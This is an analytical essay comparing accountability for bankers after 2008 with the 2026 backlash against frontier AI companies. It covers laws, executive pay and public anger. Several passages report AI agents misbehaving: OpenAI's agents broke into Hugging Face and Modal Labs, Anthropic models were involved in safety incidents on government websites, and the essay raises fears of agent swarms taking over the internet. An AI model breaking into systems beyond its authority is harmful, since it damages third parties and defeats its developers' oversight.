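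Much of the Dodd-Frank Act has nevertheless survived. Large banks hold far more capital than they did in 2008, and the biggest still have to take stress tests. Most of these rules apply to the firm, however, and regulators never finished the rule on bonuses, the provision most likely to affect bankers personally.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain passed a law aimed at individual bankers. After Barclays admitted in June 2012 that it had manipulated LIBOR, Parliament set up a commission on banking standards under the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie. The commission found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or by saying that decisions were made collectively. Parliament acted on the commission's main proposals in 2013, and the Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016.

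The regime is meant to solve the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong. Each bank must give regulators a document for every senior manager listing that person's responsibilities, such as computer systems or preventing money laundering. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to reconstruct who was in charge. A related criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail.

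The government weakened the regime before it started. The 2013 law required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. After banks objected, ministers announced in October 2015 that regulators would instead have to prove that managers had not taken them.

Regulators have punished few people under Britain's Senior Managers Regime. In their first case, in 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former head of technology at TSB, £81,620 over a computer failure that had locked customers out of their accounts. TSB had paid about 600 times as much. No prosecutor has used the criminal offence of causing a bank to fail, though Britain has had few bank failures since 2016.

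Counting fines could understate the regime's effect, because its purpose is to make managers more careful. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed reported better behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden, which suggests that it too could gradually be weakened.

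### State laws on frontier AI

The first American attempt at a strict law on frontier AI failed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

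Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report certain critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers (Governor of California, 2026). The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

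Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to have an outside firm audit them each year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a compliance audit, which can show that a company followed its plan without showing that its model is safe. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes it as forcing companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, which is 0.6 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

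Public anger had little direct influence on the California and New York laws, which the governors signed before the first large march on AI offices. Legislators such as Wiener, and Alex Bores in New York, had bills ready and kept pushing them, like the policy entrepreneurs in Culpepper and Lee's theory. But no scandal had created an opportunity for them. Companies influenced the details of the laws. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were heavily involved in California bills and ballot initiatives, with mixed results.

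Inaction in Washington also gave the states a reason to act. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore treats their laws as a national standard in practice, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for the rest of the country.

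After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, California went further and set up a system for approving outside AI auditors, with a public register due by 2029. OpenAI supported these laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the hack cannot have prompted them, though it may have made them harder to veto. An order Newsom issued a week later, telling state agencies to develop AI safety plans, has a clearer link to an incident. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order responded to alarm about rogue AI and revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

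Public worry about jobs is clearest in the laws Newsom signed on 30 September. They forbid employers to rely only on AI when disciplining or dismissing someone, and require them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. In the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the union leader Lorena Gonzalez credits workers who had demanded such rules. However, these laws regulate employers, not the companies that build AI.

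### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI regulation have asked Congress to pass a federal law overriding it. In May 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large tax and spending bill. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that public alarm would reverse the industry's gains. It also noted that Sam Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but was arguing by 2025 that none was needed.

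The Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and senators had no reason to join the losing side. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected, so the ban had organised opponents with power of their own. The White House then tried to put a ban into a defence bill. When that failed, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, recounts these attempts and argues that they would have erased the California and New York laws before either took effect. Lori Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman promoting her own bill, but the sequence of events is not in dispute. The executive order could not repeal a state law, and California's remains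 in force.

Industry lobbying is the most likely driver of this campaign, since the super PAC network Leading the Future is mainly demanding one federal law. The companies do have a practical argument for a single law. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned of an emerging patchwork of state rules. But the three frontier laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so the patchwork argument is stronger for other kinds of AI law.

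Technology companies have also responded to strict laws in one state by promoting weaker ones in others. Culpepper told Grossmann that after California adopted its strict privacy law, Amazon wrote a weaker one, which a Virginia legislator introduced and the state passed. About 20 states now have privacy laws, most of them much less demanding than California's.

### The June 2026 order and the action against Anthropic

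The federal government imposed its toughest restriction on a frontier AI developer without a new law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now need something close to a licence.

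The legal basis for the action against Anthropic was national security. Public anger probably did not cause it, since officials acted more than a month before OpenAI disclosed the hack. The government took a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days, which weakens the idea that AI developers' economic importance protects them. But the action did not make Anthropic answer to the public. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so voters could not judge whether officials had used their power well.

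### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The main bipartisan proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors had released a draft in June, before the Hugging Face hack became public. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

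The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Of the federal proposals, the Act is the closest to what the marchers want. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that its definitions would cover existing products. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

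Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

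The leak's effect fits Schattschneider's argument that the outcome of a conflict depends on who joins it. While the draft was confidential, Anthropic could discuss it with legislators on its own terms, but once critics joined the argument, the company had to make concessions. In November Dario Amodei outlined tougher legislation that would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit itself, though a company can sincerely want regulation and also prefer the version that costs its competitors most.

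The table gives each measure's status in December 2026. The last column is a judgement about which cause was the main one, as most measures had more than one cause.

| Measure | Status | Who must comply | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Frontier developers | Persistent legislators; lobbying influenced the details |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, starts January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same as California |
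| Illinois audit law | Law, starts in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Federal inaction |
| California auditor laws | Law, register due by 2029 | AI auditors | Legislators, with support from OpenAI |
| California agency order | Order in force | State agencies | Incidents |
| California workplace laws | Signed September 2026 | Employers | Union pressure and public worry |
| Order against state AI laws | Order in force | Justice Department | Industry lobbying |
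| June 2026 testing order | Order, voluntary for companies | Frontier developers that agree | National security |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Ended 1 July 2026 | Anthropic | National security |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risk; industry wish for one national rule |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | AI developers | Public anger and fear of catastrophe |
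| Anthropic's bill | Draft, under revision | Frontier developers | Industry lobbying |

### What the new Congress may do

Public alarm about AI in 2026 did not move the Congress then sitting. In late September, as the Senate began its last week before the midterms, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

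Hashim expects the Congress that takes office in January 2027 to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Trahan is already revising the bill. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses and let the government pause a model whose developer has not dealt with a catastrophic risk.

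Passing laws will be harder for Democrats than the size of their victory suggests. The day after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, whereas in 2010 they needed one. They would also need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which would take 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Congress toward lighter rules. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign, but concedes that nothing about him is certain.

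Democrats may also disagree among themselves, because they won in very different places. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide under pressure to show voters results before 2028. But a rule on testing frontier models might prevent a disaster without voters noticing any change.

The new majority's most useful power may be to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, as Levin did. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts both, and neither needs the president's approval. Democratic committee chairs could, for example, demand the internal records of the Hugging Face hack. They would have to find something as damaging as Goldman's emails, but AI executives have had years to learn from that hearing and may write their emails more carefully.

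### Speed, individual responsibility and repeal

Congress passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. AI has had no comparable crash, so any starting date for the comparison is a choice. California passed its first frontier AI law nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and after four years Congress still has not passed a comparable one. Counting from OpenAI's disclosure of the hack, Congress would have to pass a law by May 2028 to match its speed on banking. Executive officials have acted faster than legislatures on AI. Newsom issued his agency order about eight weeks after the disclosure, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without waiting for a public incident.

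Britain's law is the only one described here that holds named managers responsible for particular failures. The American state laws on frontier AI fine the company, as most of Dodd-Frank does, and a fine of $1 million would be tiny for a developer worth hundreds of billions. The published safety plans could make later cases against individuals easier, because a prosecutor or regulator could compare a company's written promise with what it did. But without a British-style list of responsibilities, someone would still have to work out who broke that promise.

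Executive orders are the easiest measures to undo. President Trump repealed Joe Biden's order on AI safety soon after returning to office in 2025, and the next president could do the same to his. Repealing a statute takes a majority and usually more time, but bankers managed to weaken theirs within a few years. Having AI laws in several states gives some protection, because a company that persuaded Illinois to drop its audits would still face the laws in California and New York. But a single act of Congress could override them all, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed in June. A federal law might be stricter at first, but if a later Congress relaxed it, as Congress relaxed Dodd-Frank in 2018, the states could restore the lost protections only if the override had expired. This is an argument for the three-year limit in the June draft.

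## Pay, careers and reputations: what bankers and AI executives lost

Most of the banking laws passed after 2008 apply to firms, so bankers could obey them without giving up any of their own money. Many bankers did lose pay, jobs or reputations without any new law requiring it. Often this happened because their banks had lost money, and it would have happened even without public anger.

### What the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers kept

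JPMorgan bought the investment bank Bear Stearns cheaply in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six months later. Many commentators assumed that the people who ran the two banks had been ruined too. On paper, Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost almost all of the $931 million that his 10.8 million shares had been worth in early 2007. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, got $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak.

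*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) adds up what the top five executives at each bank had already taken out, excluding salaries, in 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns ($ million) | Lehman Brothers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | 1,106 | 850 |
| Estimated value of their holdings in early 2000 | 800 | 600 |

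Not counting what they already owned at the start, the Bear Stearns executive team came out roughly $600 million ahead and the Lehman team roughly $400 million. Investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. Fuld took out about $520 million. Neither bank's contracts let it reclaim bonuses after the profits behind them vanished.

The study was part of an argument about whether pay had encouraged recklessness. Sceptics argued that nobody would knowingly destroy $900 million of their own wealth, even on paper. Bebchuk and his colleagues agree that the executives did not see the collapse coming, or they would have sold everything. But someone who can cash in on good results every year has a reason to risk disaster at some uncertain later date. The study shows that the executives had this incentive, but not that they acted on it. Bebchuk had also advised the Treasury office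 that regulated pay at rescued companies.

Public anger does not explain any of these gains and losses. The executives got rich when share prices rose, and when prices fell they lost the wealth they still held in shares.

### Who lost their jobs

Several heads of large banks left before most voters had heard of them.

| Executive | Left | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stan O'Neal, Merrill Lynch | October 2007 | Mortgage losses |
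| Charles Prince, Citigroup | November 2007 | Mortgage losses |
| Fred Goodwin, RBS | November 2008 | Losses and a government rescue |
| Ken Lewis, Bank of America | December 2009 | Losses at Merrill Lynch, which the bank had bought; political pressure |
| Bob Diamond, Barclays | July 2012 | The LIBOR scandal |
| John Stumpf, Wells Fargo | October 2016 | The fake accounts scandal |

Quartz's *The global bank boss merry-go-round claims another victim* describes the same pattern: some banks removed their chief executives soon after Lehman failed, and others lost theirs later because of legal scandals. Executives who lost their jobs did not always lose much money. O'Neal, for example, left Merrill Lynch with shares, options and retirement benefits worth about $161 million.

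Board members, who are supposed to supervise the chief executive, mostly stayed. At large and medium-sized American financial firms, 5.6 percent of directors left in 2006–2007 and 6.27 percent in 2008–2010, according to a study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Disciplining Bank Boards Help Drive Reforms*. *An Empirical Analysis of Director Turnover in US Banks* found that directors were more likely to leave if their bank had taken large risks before the crisis, particularly if it then did worse than its rivals. That looks like a response to performance rather than to public anger, which was directed at banks in general.

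### How quickly pay recovered

The average Wall Street bonus fell from about $191,000 for 2006 to about $101,000 for 2008, according to New York State's comptroller. It rose again for 2009, while many people were still losing their jobs. The average for 2024 was a record $244,700, though after inflation that was worth less than the 2006 average.

Losses explain most of the fall in bankers' pay, but anger probably reduced pay at Goldman Sachs. The bank made more profit in 2009 than in 2007, yet its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, received a bonus of $9 million for 2009, all in shares, compared with about $68 million for 2007. The bank had repaid its TARP money by then, so the government was not forcing it to limit pay. By 2013, Blankfein's annual pay had risen to about $23 million.

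### Taxes, caps and clawbacks

On 19 March 2009, during the row over AIG bonuses, the House voted 328 to 93 to tax bonuses at 90 percent at companies that had received more than $5 billion from TARP. The tax would have applied to employees with household incomes above $250,000 and included bonuses they had already received that year. The Senate dropped the idea. President Obama had doubts about using the tax code to punish a small group, and some lawyers thought the tax might break the constitutional ban on laws that punish particular people without a trial. AIG employees had also begun promising to return money, which made the tax seem less urgent. The House vote may have encouraged these promises, so the bill could have led some people to give up their bonuses even though it never became law.

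Milder limits did take effect. In February 2009, Congress restricted bonuses at companies receiving TARP money, and the Treasury later appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to set pay for top employees at the seven companies that had needed the most help. That October he cut those employees' cash pay by about 90 percent on average and their total pay by about half. The limits no longer applied once a company repaid the government, and several large banks hurried to do so.

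In December 2009 Britain's finance minister, Alistair Darling, announced a temporary 50 percent tax on bonuses above £25,000, to be paid by the banks. The government expected to raise about £550 million but collected about £3.5 billion, because banks still paid large bonuses. Shareholders therefore bore much of the cost. After allowing for other taxes it lost, the government raised £2.3 billion. Darling later said bankers would find ways around such a tax if a government tried it again.

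From 2014, the European Union permanently limited a senior banker's bonus to one year's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Banks responded by raising fixed pay. For example, a bank that had been paying a banker a £200,000 salary and an £800,000 bonus could, with shareholders' agreement, still pay £1 million by raising the salary to £334,000 and cutting the bonus to £666,000. The banker would lose nothing, and the bank would have less bonus to cancel in a bad year.

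The Bank of England had made that objection from the start. Britain kept the cap after leaving the EU, then abolished it in October 2023, partly to attract banks to London. Trade unions protested that ordinary workers' pay was being squeezed. Goldman Sachs soon raised its limit on London bonuses to 25 times fixed pay.

Rules for reclaiming pay, known as clawbacks, more directly target the problem Bebchuk and colleagues identified. The SEC adopted one in 2022, twelve years after Dodd-Frank ordered it to. If a listed company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any executive bonus that the errors inflated, whether or not the executive was at fault. This rule probably would not have covered the Bear Stearns and Lehman bonuses, because failed investments, not accounting corrections, wiped out the profits behind them. Britain's rules fit that case better because, since 2015, they have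 required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years in cases of misconduct or a serious failure of risk management.

One of the largest recoveries of pay from a bank's chief executive followed the fake accounts scandal at Wells Fargo. In September 2016, a week after senators berated John Stumpf on television, the bank's board cancelled $41 million of his unvested shares. It took back another $28 million the following spring. In 2020 a regulator fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. The fake accounts had earned the bank only a few million dollars in fees and never threatened its survival, so public exposure can explain these penalties but market losses cannot. Culpepper and Lee's theory would predict this effect of exposure, although in this case the result was punishment as well as regulation.

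### Fred Goodwin's pension and knighthood

When Goodwin left RBS, its board treated his departure as early retirement, which roughly doubled the value of his pension. His contract entitled him to the full amount, but under pressure from ministers and the public he agreed in June 2009 to a reduced pension of £342,500 a year. He also kept a lump sum of more than £2.5 million.

His other penalty was purely reputational. The Queen had knighted him in 2004 for services to banking, and on 31 January 2012 she cancelled the knighthood on the advice of a committee of senior officials. Britain normally withdraws honours from people who have been imprisoned or expelled from their profession, and neither had happened to Goodwin. Seven weeks earlier, the financial regulator had published a long report on the failure of RBS and explained why it was not taking action against him. This revived the complaint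 that nobody had been punished, and the government could remove a title without proving anything in court.

Darling, who had arranged the rescue of RBS, thought there was "something tawdry" about the government targeting Goodwin alone. The Institute of Directors, a business group, warned of anti-business hysteria. These objections had some merit, because Goodwin was only the best-known of many people responsible. The whole RBS board had supported the disastrous purchase of the Dutch bank ABN Amro in 2007, yet the chairman, Sir Tom McKillop, kept his knighthood.

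A second banker, the former HBOS head Sir James Crosby, lost his title after a parliamentary commission blamed him in 2013 for the bank's failure. He asked the government to remove his knighthood and gave up 30 percent of his pension.

### The wealth of AI executives

The leaders of frontier AI developers have so far lost very little, and some have become far richer during the backlash. Anthropic's seven founders each had holdings worth about $14 billion in October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). After the company's share sale on 19 November, their holdings were worth about $20 billion each (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

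Most of that is paper wealth, like Fuld's, and could disappear. But each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for some $280 million. That is almost as much as Cayne made by selling Bear Stearns shares over nine years, before adjusting for inflation. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. If they do, each will give up more money than Fuld or Cayne lost, but the pledge is not legally binding, and they would be giving the money voluntarily rather than as a penalty.

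Their employees have done well too. The average Anthropic employee stood to be worth more than $40 million (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*), but the wealth was spread unevenly. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million.

This wealth depends much more on markets than on protesters, and the share price has moved faster than public opinion of AI does. It closed at about $97 on the first day and fell to $85 on the second, during a wider fall in technology shares. That cost each founder almost $3 billion on paper. The price dropped below the $83 offer price within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune.

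Companies tell investors that public hostility could hurt them. Axios quotes a warning in SpaceX's prospectus that "societal concerns or unrest" could affect its AI business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the company. The filing also warns of "political backlash", which refers to the company's position on safety and could come from politicians even if voters liked that position (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect a company from being sued later, so the warnings are poor evidence that it has lost anything yet. Anthropic's did not put investors off.

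### Jobs and bodyguards

No head of a frontier AI developer is known to have lost the job because of public anger. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk were all still in charge in late 2026. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but over a loss of trust between him and the directors, and he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave. Outside shareholders would find it hard to remove Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1 percent of the votes. Bank of America's shareholders, by contrast, voted Ken Lewis out as chairman in 2009.

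The backlash has made AI executives less safe. Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary, and $1.29 million protecting his sister Daniela, the company's president (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). This was before the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Five days after that attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed. Liferaft, a security firm, counted seven times as many online threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February, though it sells protection against such threats.

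Not all of this spending is due to anger at AI. Meta budgeted about $22.5 million for Mark Zuckerberg's security in 2025, and he was unpopular long before ChatGPT. Dunham (2026), in *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*, says executive protection is fast becoming a standard part of pay packages. The company pays for the protection, but it cannot fully compensate an executive who is afraid for their family.

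### How AI leaders talk about jobs

Executives have changed what they say about employment. In April 2026, Amodei was still warning of a "serious employment crisis", which Altman dismissed as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. In late May, Altman said that AI was unlikely to cause a "jobs apocalypse" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026), and in June he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about it (Schwartz, *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, 2026). Microsoft's head of AI also retreated from earlier comments about automating office work (Mousicos, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, 2026). Amodei changed his position less, writing in June that he had wanted to give people time to adapt and that lasting job losses were still possible.

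Public anger is one explanation for why AI executives have begun to sound more reassuring about jobs. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) found that threats had made executives reconsider how they talk about their products. Krugman thinks the industry realised too late that predicting devastation would turn people against it. The economist David Autor suggested instead that executives may have noticed that the job market was not collapsing. In a survey of chief executives, cited in ifeng's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the share who expected AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026. This supports Autor's explanation, because many of those surveyed run companies that the public does not blame for AI and so had less need to sound reassuring.

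The clearest retreat under public pressure came from a banker, the chief executive of Standard Chartered, who soon had to apologise for saying that his bank would replace "lower-value human capital" with AI, though such an apology carries no penalty and saves no jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Everyone agrees that you hate AI*, reports that the investor Mark Cuban told AI companies in June that they would have to spend billions of dollars on the towns and artists they were disrupting, and do what those people asked. Zuckerberg responded that summer with a 6,500-word essay on the abundance that AI would bring, which Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, took as proof that executives still saw the backlash as a messaging problem.

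## How far the two cases are alike

People who expect little from the anger at AI companies often reason by analogy with 2008. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI industry, like banking before the crisis, is concentrated, complex and politically connected.
2. Both industries have angered people across party lines.
3. Anger at bankers brought little personal accountability.
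4. Anger at AI companies will therefore bring little as well.

Few people draw the comparison so bluntly. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis come close in The American Prospect, writing that events "may soon rhyme" with Obama's rescue of the banks, but they mean this as a warning that Democrats can still act on.

### Testing the premises

The AI industry is concentrated. In March 2026 eight American technology companies made up 36 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. At the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, the top eight made up 15 percent. AI is also complex in a way that could make executives harder to hold responsible. A banker could have checked the mortgages behind a security, but an AI developer often cannot explain why its model did something.

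The companies' political connections are less secure than the premise implies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that even officials who favour AI see its leaders as a liability. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". One official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" because Dario Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September and didn't mention that the company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Krugman adds that taking the industry's money may now harm candidates. But members of Congress also denounced bankers in 2009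 and 2010, and bankers still got exceptions written into the law.

The second premise is true, though shared anger does not mean shared aims. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, writes in his Mining Journal column *The rise of AI populism* (2026) that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were the main speakers at a Washington conference in September 2026 that demanded a stop to AI. In Congress, the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno complained that Amodei was causing panic, and he wants executives to stop frightening people. The California Democrat Ro Khanna objected that Sam Altman wanted the world to accept some bad outcomes, and he does not want executives making decisions about safety at all. The Tea Party and Occupy were similarly far apart on what to do about banks.

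The third premise holds only for the heads of the largest American banks, and mainly for criminal penalties. Iceland jailed the heads of its largest banks, American courts jailed dozens of people from smaller American banks, and John Stumpf of Wells Fargo lost tens of millions of dollars. Frontier AI developers resemble the largest American banks more than they resemble Colonial Bank in Alabama, so comparing them with the largest banks is reasonable, though it is also the most discouraging comparison available.

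### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all three premises were true, AI executives would escape only if the things that protected bankers also protect them.

| What protected senior American bankers | Does it protect AI executives? |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors struggled to prove intent to deceive | In fraud cases, yes; much less in negligence and nuisance suits |
| Few investigators worked on the crisis | Less so: ten states have sued OpenAI, though criminal inquiries are rare |
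| Officials preferred to settle with companies | Probably: companies have made the large payments so far |
| Officials feared harming the economy | Partly: growth depends on AI investment, and officials also fear losing to China |
| Many people shared the responsibility | Less so: a few well-known founders run the companies |

The journalist Matt Stoller offers a simpler explanation that would cover both industries. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Big Tech & AI* (2026), he argues that Americans now live under a rule of "guilty until proven wealthy" and that officials fail to enforce existing laws. If he is right, the differences in the table hardly matter. But courts convicted Sam Bankman-Fried and the heads of Enron, who had been very rich, after their companies had collapsed.

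The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. The premises concern only personal accountability, but anger at bankers probably did help to strengthen the Dodd-Frank Act. If the two cases were exactly alike, new rules for AI companies would be followed by years of lobbying to weaken them, and executives would face few penalties.

### Feared harm and public money

By the time most Americans turned on the bankers, many had already lost jobs, homes or savings. Some of the harm blamed on AI companies has also happened, such as the copying of pirated books, but much of it is still a fear. In the July 2026 hack, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that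 the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

This difference makes punishment less likely, because nobody can go to prison for damage that has not occurred, but it makes prevention more likely, because people still have time to act. Altman said the hack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later said the industry might have to slow down. The collapse of two Bear Stearns funds in 2007 was a similar warning about mortgages, but few voters heard about it.

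The law can punish people for creating a danger. Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers in its headline and argues that they should face severe consequences if they "mess up". Drink-driving laws are stricter, since they punish drivers who have not hit anyone. The nearest American equivalents for AI are the state laws on frontier models, which fine companies but not executives.

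Banks received public money, and AI companies have had no comparable rescue. Taxpayers therefore have less reason to feel cheated by AI companies, which probably reduces public anger. The lack of a rescue also means that nobody has the kind of authority over AI companies that the government gained over banks. The government could cut pay at the firms that had needed the most help, and the inspector general for TARP, the bank rescue program, pursued bankers who had lied to get the money.

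### Insiders who want limits

Few senior bankers asked the government to restrain them before the crash. In July 2007 Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. He meant that Citigroup could not stop lending while its competitors continued, but he did not ask regulators to make all the banks stop.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, many employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing progress, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

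The number of signatures passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Culpepper and Lee think scandals work in much the same way, by letting people discover that others share their view. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Huxiu, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车*). Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day that preaching doom and centralising control was itself more dangerous, although Meta's chief AI scientist had signed.

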